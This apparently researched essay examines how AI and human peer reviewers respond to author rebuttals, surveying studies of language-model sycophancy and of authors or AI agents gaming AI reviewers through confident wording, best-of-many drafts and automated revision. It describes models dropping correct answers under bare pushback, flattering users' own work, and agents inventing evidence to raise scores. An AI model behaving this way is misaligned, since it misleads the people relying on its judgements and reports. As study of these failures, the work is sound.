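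Many scores stayed the same for reasons unrelated to how reviewers judged a reply. In 2025, authors did not reply to 34% of the reviews whose scores stayed the same. Reviewers took part in the discussion for only about half of all reviews. Kargaran and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of the reviewers who took part raised their rating. This may overstate how persuadable they were, because reviewers who have decided to raise a score are more likely to write back.

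Some scores change without any rebuttal. According to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), reviewers revised their reviews in 2.82% of cases when authors had sent no reply. This is roughly the human equivalent of a comparison missing from the AI experiments, in which the reviewer looks at the paper again without a rebuttal. The figure probably understates how often reviewers would reconsider on their own, because authors who don't reply may have papers with little chance of acceptance. Kargaran and colleagues also found that many reviewers changed their scores, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews becoming public, before most authors could have prepared a reply.

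Reviewers who can see the other reviews may also move their scores towards their colleagues'. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) found that final scores in the ACL 2018 data depended largely on the reviewer's first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. The authors' reply had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers. Kargaran and colleagues found the same two predictors at ICLR. Reviewers who started low were more likely to raise their scores, especially if the others had rated the paper higher, and disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% over the rebuttal period. Moving towards colleagues' scores can be reasonable because their reviews contain information, but it isn't a response to the authors.

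The largest study of individual reviewers follows 73,000 ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, removed the scores from the reviews and had a Gemini model guess each score from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores in 31.9% of cases where the text read more favourably than the score, compared with 8.3% where it read less favourably.

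They then tried to predict which scores would rise in 6,705 reviews where the authors and reviewer had engaged with each other. They measured how often a model gave a higher ranking to a review whose score rose than to one whose score didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only information from the first review, the result was 0.747, so much of the change in scores was predictable before the authors replied. Adding information from the exchange raised the result to 0.804, so the reply still mattered.

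This does not prove that reviewers make up their minds in advance. A review with mild criticisms and a low score may be easy to answer, so a good reply would raise the score for legitimate reasons already hinted at in the first review. Most of the patterns in the exchange that held up best across both years and models were ways for a rebuttal to fail. This study is not independent of the one by Kargaran and colleagues, who had before-and-after scores for 73,231 reviews from the same two years.

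Both studies are correlational, so they don't show what causes scores to rise. Kargaran and colleagues had a model label the tactics in authors' replies for a sample of 4,000 papers. Clarifications backed by evidence tended to go with score increases, and vague or generic defences with unchanged scores, which is roughly how a good reviewer would respond. But replies that agreed or disagreed with the reviewer without support also went with increases, almost as strongly as those with evidence. That label covers both authors who concede a point and authors who flatly deny it, so the result can't show whether insistence works on human reviewers. All of these estimates varied a lot when the researchers repeated the analysis.

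Small score changes can decide whether a paper is accepted. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that, on a scale with half-point steps, 65.6% of half-point changes crossed or touched a boundary between two recommendations. These changes affect the order of the papers, which a uniform rise in scores would not.

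Human reviewers also face pressure when authors know who they are. According to ICLR, the threats that followed the 2026 leak left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. An AI reviewer has no reputation or career to protect, so it can't be intimidated in this way. But the anonymity that usually protects human reviewers won't stop a model from raising its score in response to a confident reply.

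### Promises that authors don't keep

Many rebuttals promise evidence instead of providing it. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used a language model to extract the commitments authors made in their replies at ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024, and to check whether the final papers fulfilled them. Authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper at ICLR and 4.1 at EMNLP, and one ICLR paper had 59. About 24% of the ICLR commitments and 27% of the EMNLP ones were missing from the final versions.

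Experiments and comparisons were the most common missing items, making up 28% of the unkept commitments at ICLR and 32% at EMNLP. Discussions of a paper's limitations came next, at 16% and 18%. Chen and Gurevych don't treat a missing item as a sign of bad faith, since authors may have run a promised experiment and got an inconclusive result, or had too little time before the final deadline. Readers still lose out, because a reviewer may have raised the score in return for an experiment that never appeared.

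These percentages are rough. When the researchers tested the checking on a sample, human judges accepted the reference answers only 73% of the time, and three language models scored between 74% and 78%. If the checker was wrong about a quarter of the time, its mistakes could account for much of the 24%, or it could have missed other broken promises. The count also includes statements that a change had already been made. The study covers 7,192 ICLR papers, but the conference accepted about 3,700 that year. The rest would have had no final conference version to check, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled them.

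Reviewers should still give some promises more credit than others. A promise to define a term or fix a typing error is easy to keep, so a reviewer can reasonably assume that the authors will do it. But an AI reviewer that raises its score for a promise to run a missing control is giving credit for a result that nobody has yet. This was the case in Sahu and colleagues' experiment, where a model made the offers on behalf of authors who had never seen them.

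### Do people dig in where models give way?

The evidence that AI reviewers give in to rebuttals is stronger than the evidence that human reviewers stick to their initial scores. Two models raised most of their scores after a reply that contained nothing new, and a third became much more lenient after replies that contained no new results. The only randomized trial of human reviewers was small and found no significant anchoring. We also can't tell from conference records how many of the unchanged scores should have changed. The table compares the main results.

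| Reviewers | What came between the two scores | Scores raised | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 | A confident reply with no evidence | 81% or 89% | +0.42 and +0.65 |
| 54 researchers in the anchoring trial | A corrected figure, with no argument | 28% | +0.39 |
| ICLR 2025 reviewers | Real replies, new results and other reviewers' scores | 23% | +0.37 |

The average changes were similar for the AI and human reviewers. The two models raised nearly every score a little, while about a quarter of the people raised theirs by a point or more and the rest left theirs unchanged. Part of this difference comes from the scales, since the people could only change scores in whole steps. A person who felt slightly more positive about a paper would usually leave the score alone.

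The larger problem is that the people and the models received different things. The researchers in the trial saw strong evidence but no argument from the authors, while the two models saw an argument but no evidence. Reviewers at ICLR got both, along with their colleagues' opinions, though many got no reply. So the trial tests whether people reject a valid correction, and the AI experiment tests whether models accept an unsupported one. We can't tell from either result how the other kind of reviewer would have done.

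It's quite possible that human reviewers also give in to confident replies. None of these studies tested people with an evidence-free rebuttal under controlled conditions, and the conference data don't settle the question. AI reviewers may also reject valid corrections. Sahu and colleagues' empiricist turned down about a quarter of the papers that ICLR accepted, even after reading the rebuttals. But their agent had no new results to offer, so some of those refusals may have been justified. A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers and first reviews, then test each with no reply, a reply without evidence and a reply containing the missing experiment.

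## Why does a challenge change a language model's answer?

Most research on why models change their answers when challenged has used quiz questions, because these have known right answers. Researchers can count how often a model abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. Papers have no known correct score, so experiments on AI reviewers can show that a model changed a score but not whether the new score is closer to the truth.

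### The same counterargument as a reply and as an option

Kim and Khashabi (2025) note in *Challenging the Evaluator* that language models give way easily when a user disagrees, yet do fairly well when developers use them to judge which of two answers is better. Both tasks involve choosing between conflicting answers, so Kim and Khashabi gave models the same pairs of answers both as a user's disagreement and as a pair to judge.

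The researchers drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers then collected questions on which another model had disagreed with it, between 66 and 119 per set on average. The first model was right in about half of these disputes, and the challenger in the rest.

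In the conversational version, the model gave its answer and then received the challenger's full reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, the model saw both answers in a single message and chose which was more accurate. The table shows how often, on average, the eight models chose the challenger's answer.

| Model's first answer | Challenge as a follow-up | Both answers side by side |
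|---|---|---|
| Right | 45.2% | 31.1% |
| Wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |
| All disputes | 56.1% | 43.6% |

The follow-up made models more likely to switch answers, whether or not the new answer was better. The extra corrections nearly cancelled out the extra mistakes, so the effect on accuracy was small. Accuracy on the disputed questions rose by roughly 12 points side by side and 11 points in conversation. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

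The size and direction of the effect depended on the model. Llama 3.3 switched in 86.0% of conversations and 56.5% of side-by-side comparisons, and GPT-4.1 switched in 36.2% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-V3's gap was small enough to be chance, and GPT-4o mini switched more often when it saw the answers side by side.

### Detailed and casual challenges

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the challenge contained. Models adopted the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time when they saw its full reasoning, 43.3% when half the reasoning was missing and 24.1% when they saw only the answer. The same order held when the model's first answer was right, so longer wrong arguments were more persuasive than shorter ones.

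Models were also more likely to switch when the challenger's argument was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both sides' reasoning in 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. The challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher on average when the challenged model switched, and the model's own scored 2.58 points higher when it held firm. The two groups differ by about half a standard deviation, so in many disputes the model switched to the weaker argument or rejected the stronger one.

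The researchers then replaced the formal challenges with short, casual remarks. A flat statement that another answer was right, with no reasons, persuaded the models 84.5% of the time and made them abandon 75.7% of their right answers. The formal message that gave only an answer, with just as little evidence, had persuaded them 24.1% of the time. The casual statement also did better than a complete argument. Tone is probably not the whole explanation, because the formal message also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis and the casual one did not.

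### Three explanations

Researchers have offered several reasons why a challenge works, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training on human approval has rewarded agreement | Models give way more after that training, and less when the user won't see the answer |
| The latest message in a conversation carries extra weight | The same claim persuades more when it comes last, whoever makes it |
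| An objection is evidence of a mistake | Models give way more to objectors who are more likely to be right |

Kim and Khashabi's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two versions differed in several ways. In the conversation, the challenger's answer came last, it came from the user, and the model had already given the other answer.

### Training on human approval

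A chatbot first learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and then learns from people's judgements about which of two replies is better. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this last stage will teach the model to agree.

The classic evidence for this account comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to have written it. An AI reviewer is in a similar position when it judges an author's work.

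Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's training data. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful replies. When the researchers selected replies more strongly for approval, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for this explanation is observational, and that it doesn't separate the effect of people's preferences from that of the training method.

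In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the account more directly with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. In one test, a user disputed the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | After learning to predict text | After example conversations | After preference training |
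|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

All three models gave way to challenges most often at a stage before preference training, which lowered the rate in two of them. Training on example conversations may have raised the rate more than the table suggests. SmolLM3's rate had fallen to 24.5% after an intermediate stage, and the example conversations then raised it to 53.4%. Across this test and two others, which measured agreement with opinions and flattering personal advice, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

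Human approval may still have had an indirect influence, because larger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues found that the replies marked as preferred were more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three families, as the older account predicts. The results make it unlikely that preference training is the main cause in these models, but a large commercial model could differ.

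Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models change their answers depending on who will see them. They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, factual questions that each model could answer correctly, along with a user's mistaken belief. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, but training could also produce a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

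*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of longer arguments, suggests the opposite. A model played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Some of the models it argued with showed their reasoning, which still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the turns where they gave in. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user. Both studies may be right, because they applied different kinds of pressure. The first used a single mistaken remark, which the model could weigh as evidence. In *SPINE*, the user made a new argument every turn and never gave way, so a model might concede without being convinced.

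### The order of turns

A model has already committed to an answer when a follow-up arrives, and this commitment should make the answer harder to change. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from another model, whose stated accuracy they controlled. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when that choice was hidden. Despite this pull towards consistency, Kim and Khashabi's models gave way more in conversation.

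Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other answer. The ideal reasoner's confidence falls to (0.75 × 0.3) ÷ (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 56%, so it keeps its answer. When advice contradicted the models, they lost more confidence than the ideal reasoner would, and they gave contradicting advice much more weight than supporting advice.

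This heavy weighting of criticism could explain much of Kim and Khashabi's result even if the last message has no special influence. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a false claim also swayed models when it came in the opening message, before they had answered. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to keep each answer's source and wording fixed and change only which answer came last.

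### Treating an objection as evidence

People often object because they have noticed a real mistake, so a model that reconsiders may be making a sensible inference. Shapira and colleagues found several signs of this. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and they followed it more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

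An unsupported claim still shifted models' answers more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and *BASIL* (2025) reports a similar difference. So a model's response to a claim depends on more than how likely its source is to be right.

Shapira and colleagues also found that the models most resistant to users were the least open to correction. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. In two small open models, the researchers disabled the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreeing with mistaken users. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources.

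These findings concern factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's own work, so an AI reviewer could have one weakness without the other.

Questioning a model's answer can improve its accuracy even when the challenge gives no reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the answers of four small open models in this way. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had room for only a few sentences in reply, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change that could be due to chance. When it could write several hundred words, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

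Lee derives a break-even rule from these two rates. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. A challenge raises accuracy only when *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B started at 66%, below its threshold of 76%.

### When the objector is the author

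An objection is evidence of a mistake only if the objector is more likely to speak up when something is wrong. Suppose 20 of a reviewer's 100 criticisms are mistaken. A disinterested reader objects to 12 of those 20 and, through misunderstanding, to 8 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 20 criticisms this reader disputes, 60% are mistaken, so the reviewer should take the objections seriously.

Now suppose an author who wants the paper accepted disputes all 100 criticisms. The chance that a disputed criticism is mistaken is still 20%, as it was before the author replied. Real authors concede some points, so their objections carry a little information, and their concessions carry more because they go against the author's interest. Authors also know their experiments best, but that helps a reviewer only if the reply contains something to check.

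Lee's rule implies that if a reviewer treats authors like other users, a challenge that would improve a model with mediocre quiz scores can make the reviewer worse, because its criticisms are usually right. Suppose 8 of a reviewer's 100 criticisms are false, which is the higher of the two rates in Guo's check of Claude Opus's criticisms against the papers' text. If the reviewer responded to a bare challenge as Qwen3-4B did, it would withdraw three or four false criticisms and twelve or thirteen valid ones. This is only an illustration, because the withdrawal rates come from a small model answering quizzes, and some criticisms can be wrong without the text contradicting them.

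People are wary of speakers with something to gain, and they find scientific research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it, according to research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026). None of the experiments on language models described above varied whether the objector had something to gain. A test could attribute the same objection to the author, to another reviewer and to a disinterested expert. If the model changed its verdict equally often for all three, it would be ignoring motive. Where a reviewing system passes the rebuttal to the model as the user's next message, the author may also benefit from the extra weight that models give to what users say.

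### How often models give way

SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to an invented citation. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), about 58% of cases counted as sycophantic. Most of the changes were from wrong to right, and about 15% of cases went from right to wrong.

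*FIGS* (2026) criticises the 58% figure for counting a model as sycophantic when it corrects a mistake. The later *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model drops a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when given relevant evidence. An AI reviewer can make similar errors by dropping a valid criticism when a rebuttal adds nothing new, or by keeping a mistaken criticism when the rebuttal gives good evidence against it.

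Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, measured both sycophancy and stubbornness on two physics problems. They presented one answer to the model as its own earlier answer and had a user argue for another, then swapped the two answers. A model scored as sycophantic only if it followed the user in both cases, and as stubborn only if it kept its supposed answer in both. Each trait was scored from 0 to 1. They tested 17 combinations of OpenAI models and reasoning settings.

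In one study, newer models and those told to reason more were generally less sycophantic. On a problem about a ball rolling down a ramp, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.97 for sycophancy, while GPT-5 scored 0.03 or less at every reasoning setting. On a harder problem that required reading a diagram, GPT-5 scored 0.10 or less, but GPT-5 nano scored 1.0 however much it reasoned. Models seemed to defer mainly when they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

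At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 was the only clearly stubborn model. On the diagram problem it scored 0 for sycophancy and 0.76 for stubbornness, and was right only 37.5% of the time on its own. A test that measured only sycophancy would have given it a perfect score. The study covered only two problems and included no significance tests, so it is stronger evidence that the two faults need separate measures than that newer models have overcome either one.

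Evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In Lee's experiment, longer replies greatly increased corrections but didn't reduce the share of right answers that models abandoned. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that reason about images, found no consistent link between the length of their reasoning and their sycophancy.

Commercial models tested in the second half of 2026 still gave in, especially in long arguments. *SPINE* used 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. The table shows the share of questions on which each model ended up asserting the falsehood itself. These shares include the 2 to 8% of questions on which the model's first reply had already failed to state the correct position.

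| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The models gave in less often on 100 questions that rested on a social stereotype, yielding on between 20% and 62% of them within 25 turns. Authors rarely get 25 replies at a conference, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to conference review. The longer test is closer to an automated research system that lets its writer argue with its reviewer indefinitely.

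*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models. It gave thirteen models correct student solutions to engineering problems, each with a message from the student insisting the work was wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, they rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. Skill at solving the problems only partly predicted which models resisted the student's challenge.

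Not all of this yielding was sycophancy. The student also told the model that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the solution, which would be good evidence if true. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about the same correct work neutrally, so they can't say how many solutions the models would have rejected without the pressure.

### Confidence stated before the verdict

An author can also show confidence before the reviewer has reached a verdict, when there is nothing yet to retract. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested this with 20 short excerpts from the methods sections of clinical studies. Ten contained one major flaw, and the other ten were the same excerpts with the flaw corrected. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each excerpt under seven framings, some of which expressed confidence or claimed authority, each combined with three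 stated levels of expertise, producing 4,200 responses.

The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 cases, and neither confidence nor authority made this more common. This looks much better than the results of the planted-fault experiments on whole papers, in which AI reviewers often missed the problem. But a single major flaw in a short passage is much easier to find than an overstated conclusion in a full paper, and some of those experiments used older models.

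The most common mistake was to demand changes to sound work. Anthropic's models recommended major revision for 14.5% of the corrected excerpts and OpenAI's for 48.8%. Confident and authoritative framings seemed to make this mistake more likely, though the overall effect of framing was not statistically significant. Both companies' models made it substantially more often in the consumer chat products than through the programming interface that software developers use. An author who pastes a draft into a chat window may therefore get a different verdict than a conference that runs the same company's model through the programming interface.

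Authors have good reason to object to reviewers this quick to find fault. At the rates Lee measured for Qwen3-4B, even a challenge that contains no argument does more good than harm once more than about 24% of a reviewer's criticisms are wrong. How strongly a reviewer should resist authors' objections therefore depends on how often it is wrong, which can vary with the vendor and even the interface.

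## What changes when authors are rewarded for convincing the reviewer?

A confident claim is a sign of good research only if authors mostly make such claims when they are true. It becomes a less reliable sign once authors are rewarded for high scores, because people with weak papers start making the same claims as people with strong ones. Authors can also write many drafts and submit whichever one an AI reviewer scores highest, and AI agents that write papers can do this automatically.

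### How a claim loses its meaning

At a hypothetical conference, 300 of the 1,000 submissions are strong papers. 90% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones call their main result a breakthrough. That makes 270 strong papers and 210 weak ones, so a paper that makes the claim has a 56% chance of being strong (270 of 480). The claim is informative even though many weak papers make it, because strong papers are three times as likely to make it.

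Authors then learn that the claim raises scores, and the shares of strong and weak papers that make it rise to 95% and 90%. That is 285 strong papers and 630 weak ones, so the chance that a paper making the claim is strong falls to 31%. A reviewer learns almost nothing from the claim, since the chance was 30% before anyone read the abstract.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
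| Strong papers that make the claim | 270 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Weak papers that make the claim | 210 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Chance that a paper with the claim is strong | 56% | 31% |
| Chance that a paper without the claim is strong | 6% | 18% |

A reviewer that trusts the claim as much as before will expect about 515 of the 915 papers that make it to be strong, when only 285 are. It will also be unfair to modest authors, because it will give a paper without the claim a 6% chance of being strong, when the true figure is 18%.

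A reviewer that notices the change avoids these mistakes, but it has still lost a useful signal. Suppose it has to pick the better of one strong and one weak paper using only the claim, and tosses a coin when both or neither make it. It picks the strong paper 80% of the time before the reward and 52.5% afterwards. Authors also have no reason to go back to modest wording, since a paper with the claim still looks more likely to be strong than one without it (31% against 18%).

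AI reviewers may adjust to persuasive wording more slowly than human reviewers, who can become cynical about it within a single conference season. A model probably learned to give weight to such wording from papers written before anyone was writing for AI reviewers, and it will keep doing so until its developer trains a new version.

### How cheap papers and cheap reviews reinforce each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how these habits could take over a field. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between judging by superficial signals and checking carefully. Over time, each group moves towards whichever choice brings greater rewards.

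Some invented numbers illustrate authors' incentives. An accepted paper is worth 10 units to its author, and a paper designed for acceptance takes 1 unit less effort to produce than an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 10% of papers designed for acceptance. Reviewers who rely on signals that are easy to produce accept 30% and 50%, respectively. Designing papers for acceptance then benefits authors more once over 40% of reviews rely on such signals. If AI tools increase the effort saved to 2 units, this threshold falls to 20%, even though no reviewer's standards have changed.

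Reviewers have a threshold too. If authors submit more papers, or papers that take longer to check, careful reviewing takes more time and signals that are easy to check become more attractive. Under these conditions the model has two stable outcomes. In one, careful reviewing and exploratory research support each other, and in the other, low-effort reviewing and research aimed at acceptance do. A field can get stuck in the bad outcome without anyone having chosen it, because an author or reviewer who changes alone ends up worse off.

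Liu and colleagues present this as a warning, not a forecast, and their numerical results use made-up inputs. Nobody has measured how much cheap reviewing changes what authors write, or how much a rise in submissions changes how carefully reviewers work. Liu and colleagues cite one sign that novel research might lose out. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not.

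### Keeping the best-scored draft

An author can raise a paper's score without improving the paper by producing several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. Each score reflects the quality of the draft, the reviewer's consistent errors (such as overrating assertive wording) and random variation between runs, so picking the highest score selects for all three.

Suppose the scores of one paper's drafts have a standard deviation of one point, with half of the variance due to luck, a quarter to the reviewer's consistent errors, and a quarter to real differences in quality. Assuming all three are independent and follow bell curves, the table shows how far the best-scored draft will score above the average draft and how much of that gap comes from each source.

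| Drafts scored | Average rise in score | From luck | From the reviewer's errors | From better research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Only a quarter of the rise in score is real improvement, however many drafts the author tries. Scoring the winning draft again removes the luck on average, because the new run's random errors are independent of those that raised its first score. The reviewer's consistent errors would remain and make up half of what was left.

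Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured how much of an apparent improvement in review scores is luck. They used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main language-technology conferences and scores them from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. As a baseline, it also reviewed the unedited papers ten times. The table compares the last score with the first.

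| What the model could change | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial wording only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial edits, but they also rose for 27% of papers without any edits. The edits still had a small real effect, since falls were also less common with them. The comparison uses the last version of each paper, so it isn't inflated by selection. An author who kept the best of ten scores would have seen more rises in every row, including the first.

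Letting the model invent evidence helped less than superficial editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that invented material made the papers inconsistent, or that the model tended to avoid inventing evidence. No people read the edited papers, so we can't rule out that some of the rewording made them clearer.

### A system that revises rejected papers

The system in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) changes a paper's experiments as well as its wording. An AI agent starts from an existing paper and its code, edits the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the paper. An AI reviewer then reads the new version and returns criticism and a score for the next round. The reviewer never sees earlier versions or scores, but the agent keeps its full history. The agent is not allowed to replace the paper's central idea. Five rounds cost about $65 per paper.

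The researchers ran this on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline accepts. The original human reviews guided the first revision, and the AI reviewer's criticism guided the other four. The reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 out of 10 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53. All 30 of the best revisions scored at least 6, compared with 12 of the original papers.

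These are averages of each paper's highest score, so they include the selection effect. The researchers also report every round's score for ten randomly chosen papers, which lets readers compare the best version with the last.

| Version of the ten papers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 5.0 |
| Round 2 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 5.8 |
| Round 4 | 5.7 |
| Round 5 | 5.8 |
| Best round for each paper | 6.6 |

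The best versions gained 1.3 points, but the last versions gained only 0.5. After five rounds, five of the ten papers scored higher than the original, four scored the same and one scored lower. With so few papers, the standard error of the 0.5-point gain is about 0.37, so the gain could be due to chance.

Picking the highest-scoring of five revisions could by itself produce a gain as large as the reported 1.16 points. A paper's score varied between revisions with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so even if no revision had improved anything, the best of five scores would be about 1.25 points above the average. Some of the variation must reflect real changes to the papers, though, so this calculation gives an upper limit on the role of luck.

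There is better evidence that the revisions themselves raised scores. Vats and colleagues report that the average score for all 30 papers rose over successive rounds, and selection can't inflate an average that includes every paper. When they gave the agent no review, only the same general instruction each round to criticise its own work, its scores rose much less. But the reviewer's feedback may have helped either by pointing out real weaknesses or by showing the agent what this reviewer scores highly.

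The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or thin evidence, but only 2 of 18 that concerned novelty or significance. This suggests that it did more than find flattering wording, which might have worked well on novelty, where claims are easy to reword. But the agent also had instructions to record a weakness as unresolved if fixing it meant replacing the main idea, which may explain part of the gap.

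The reviewer could also check novelty by searching an index of about a million papers. Fourteen of the novelty objections that survived to the last round cited specific earlier work. The researchers looked up all 23 cited papers and found that each existed and supported the objection. For the new experiments, the reviewer had only the manuscript. It kept its objections where it had outside evidence and usually dropped them where it had to take the agent's word. The new results may well be sound, but AI agents sometimes fabricate results, and this reviewer had no way to check.

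### Does a second AI reviewer settle the matter?

Vats and colleagues checked whether their agent had only learned to please one reviewer. They had a second reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score every version from the main experiment, and never showed its reviews to the agent. The average score rose from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best revisions. They conclude that the gains in quality are genuine and don't come from optimising for a single reviewer.

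The test rules out the possibility that the whole gain came from quirks found only in the first reviewer. The Stanford tool's scores rose by a little over half as much as the first reviewer's, which fits a mixture of real improvement and luck, though the two reviewers may spread their scores differently. It's unclear whether "best revision" means the version the first reviewer preferred or the one the Stanford tool scored highest. If the first reviewer chose it, luck in that reviewer's scoring doesn't affect the Stanford score, but if the Stanford tool chose it, the second result has the same selection problem as the first.

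Agreement is also weak evidence if the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for 60 ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the average correlation between three AI reviewers was 0.48. These figures suggest that AI reviewers share opinions that human reviewers don't.

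But human scores are too noisy for anything to match them closely. The correlation between two people's scores in Baumann and colleagues' sample was only about 0.14. If people and models were all measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a human score and an AI score should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The observed correlation of 0.15 is lower, as we would expect if the AI models shared errors, but with 60 papers the difference could be due to chance.

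The rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues gives more direct evidence that AI reviewers share errors. Rewriting raised scores from both OpenAI and Anthropic reviewers, and the increase was significant in nearly all 24 combinations of instruction, rewriting model and reviewer. A second reviewer would therefore have confirmed the "improvement" in these papers too.

The two reviewers in *AppliedScientist* agree with people reasonably well on ordinary papers. Across 650 ICLR papers, the system's own reviewer had a correlation of 0.57 with the average human rating, and the Stanford tool had one of 0.51. But most of those authors weren't writing for an AI reviewer. A score that tracks quality well in their papers can stop doing so in papers that an agent has revised five times to raise that score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure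 when it becomes a target.

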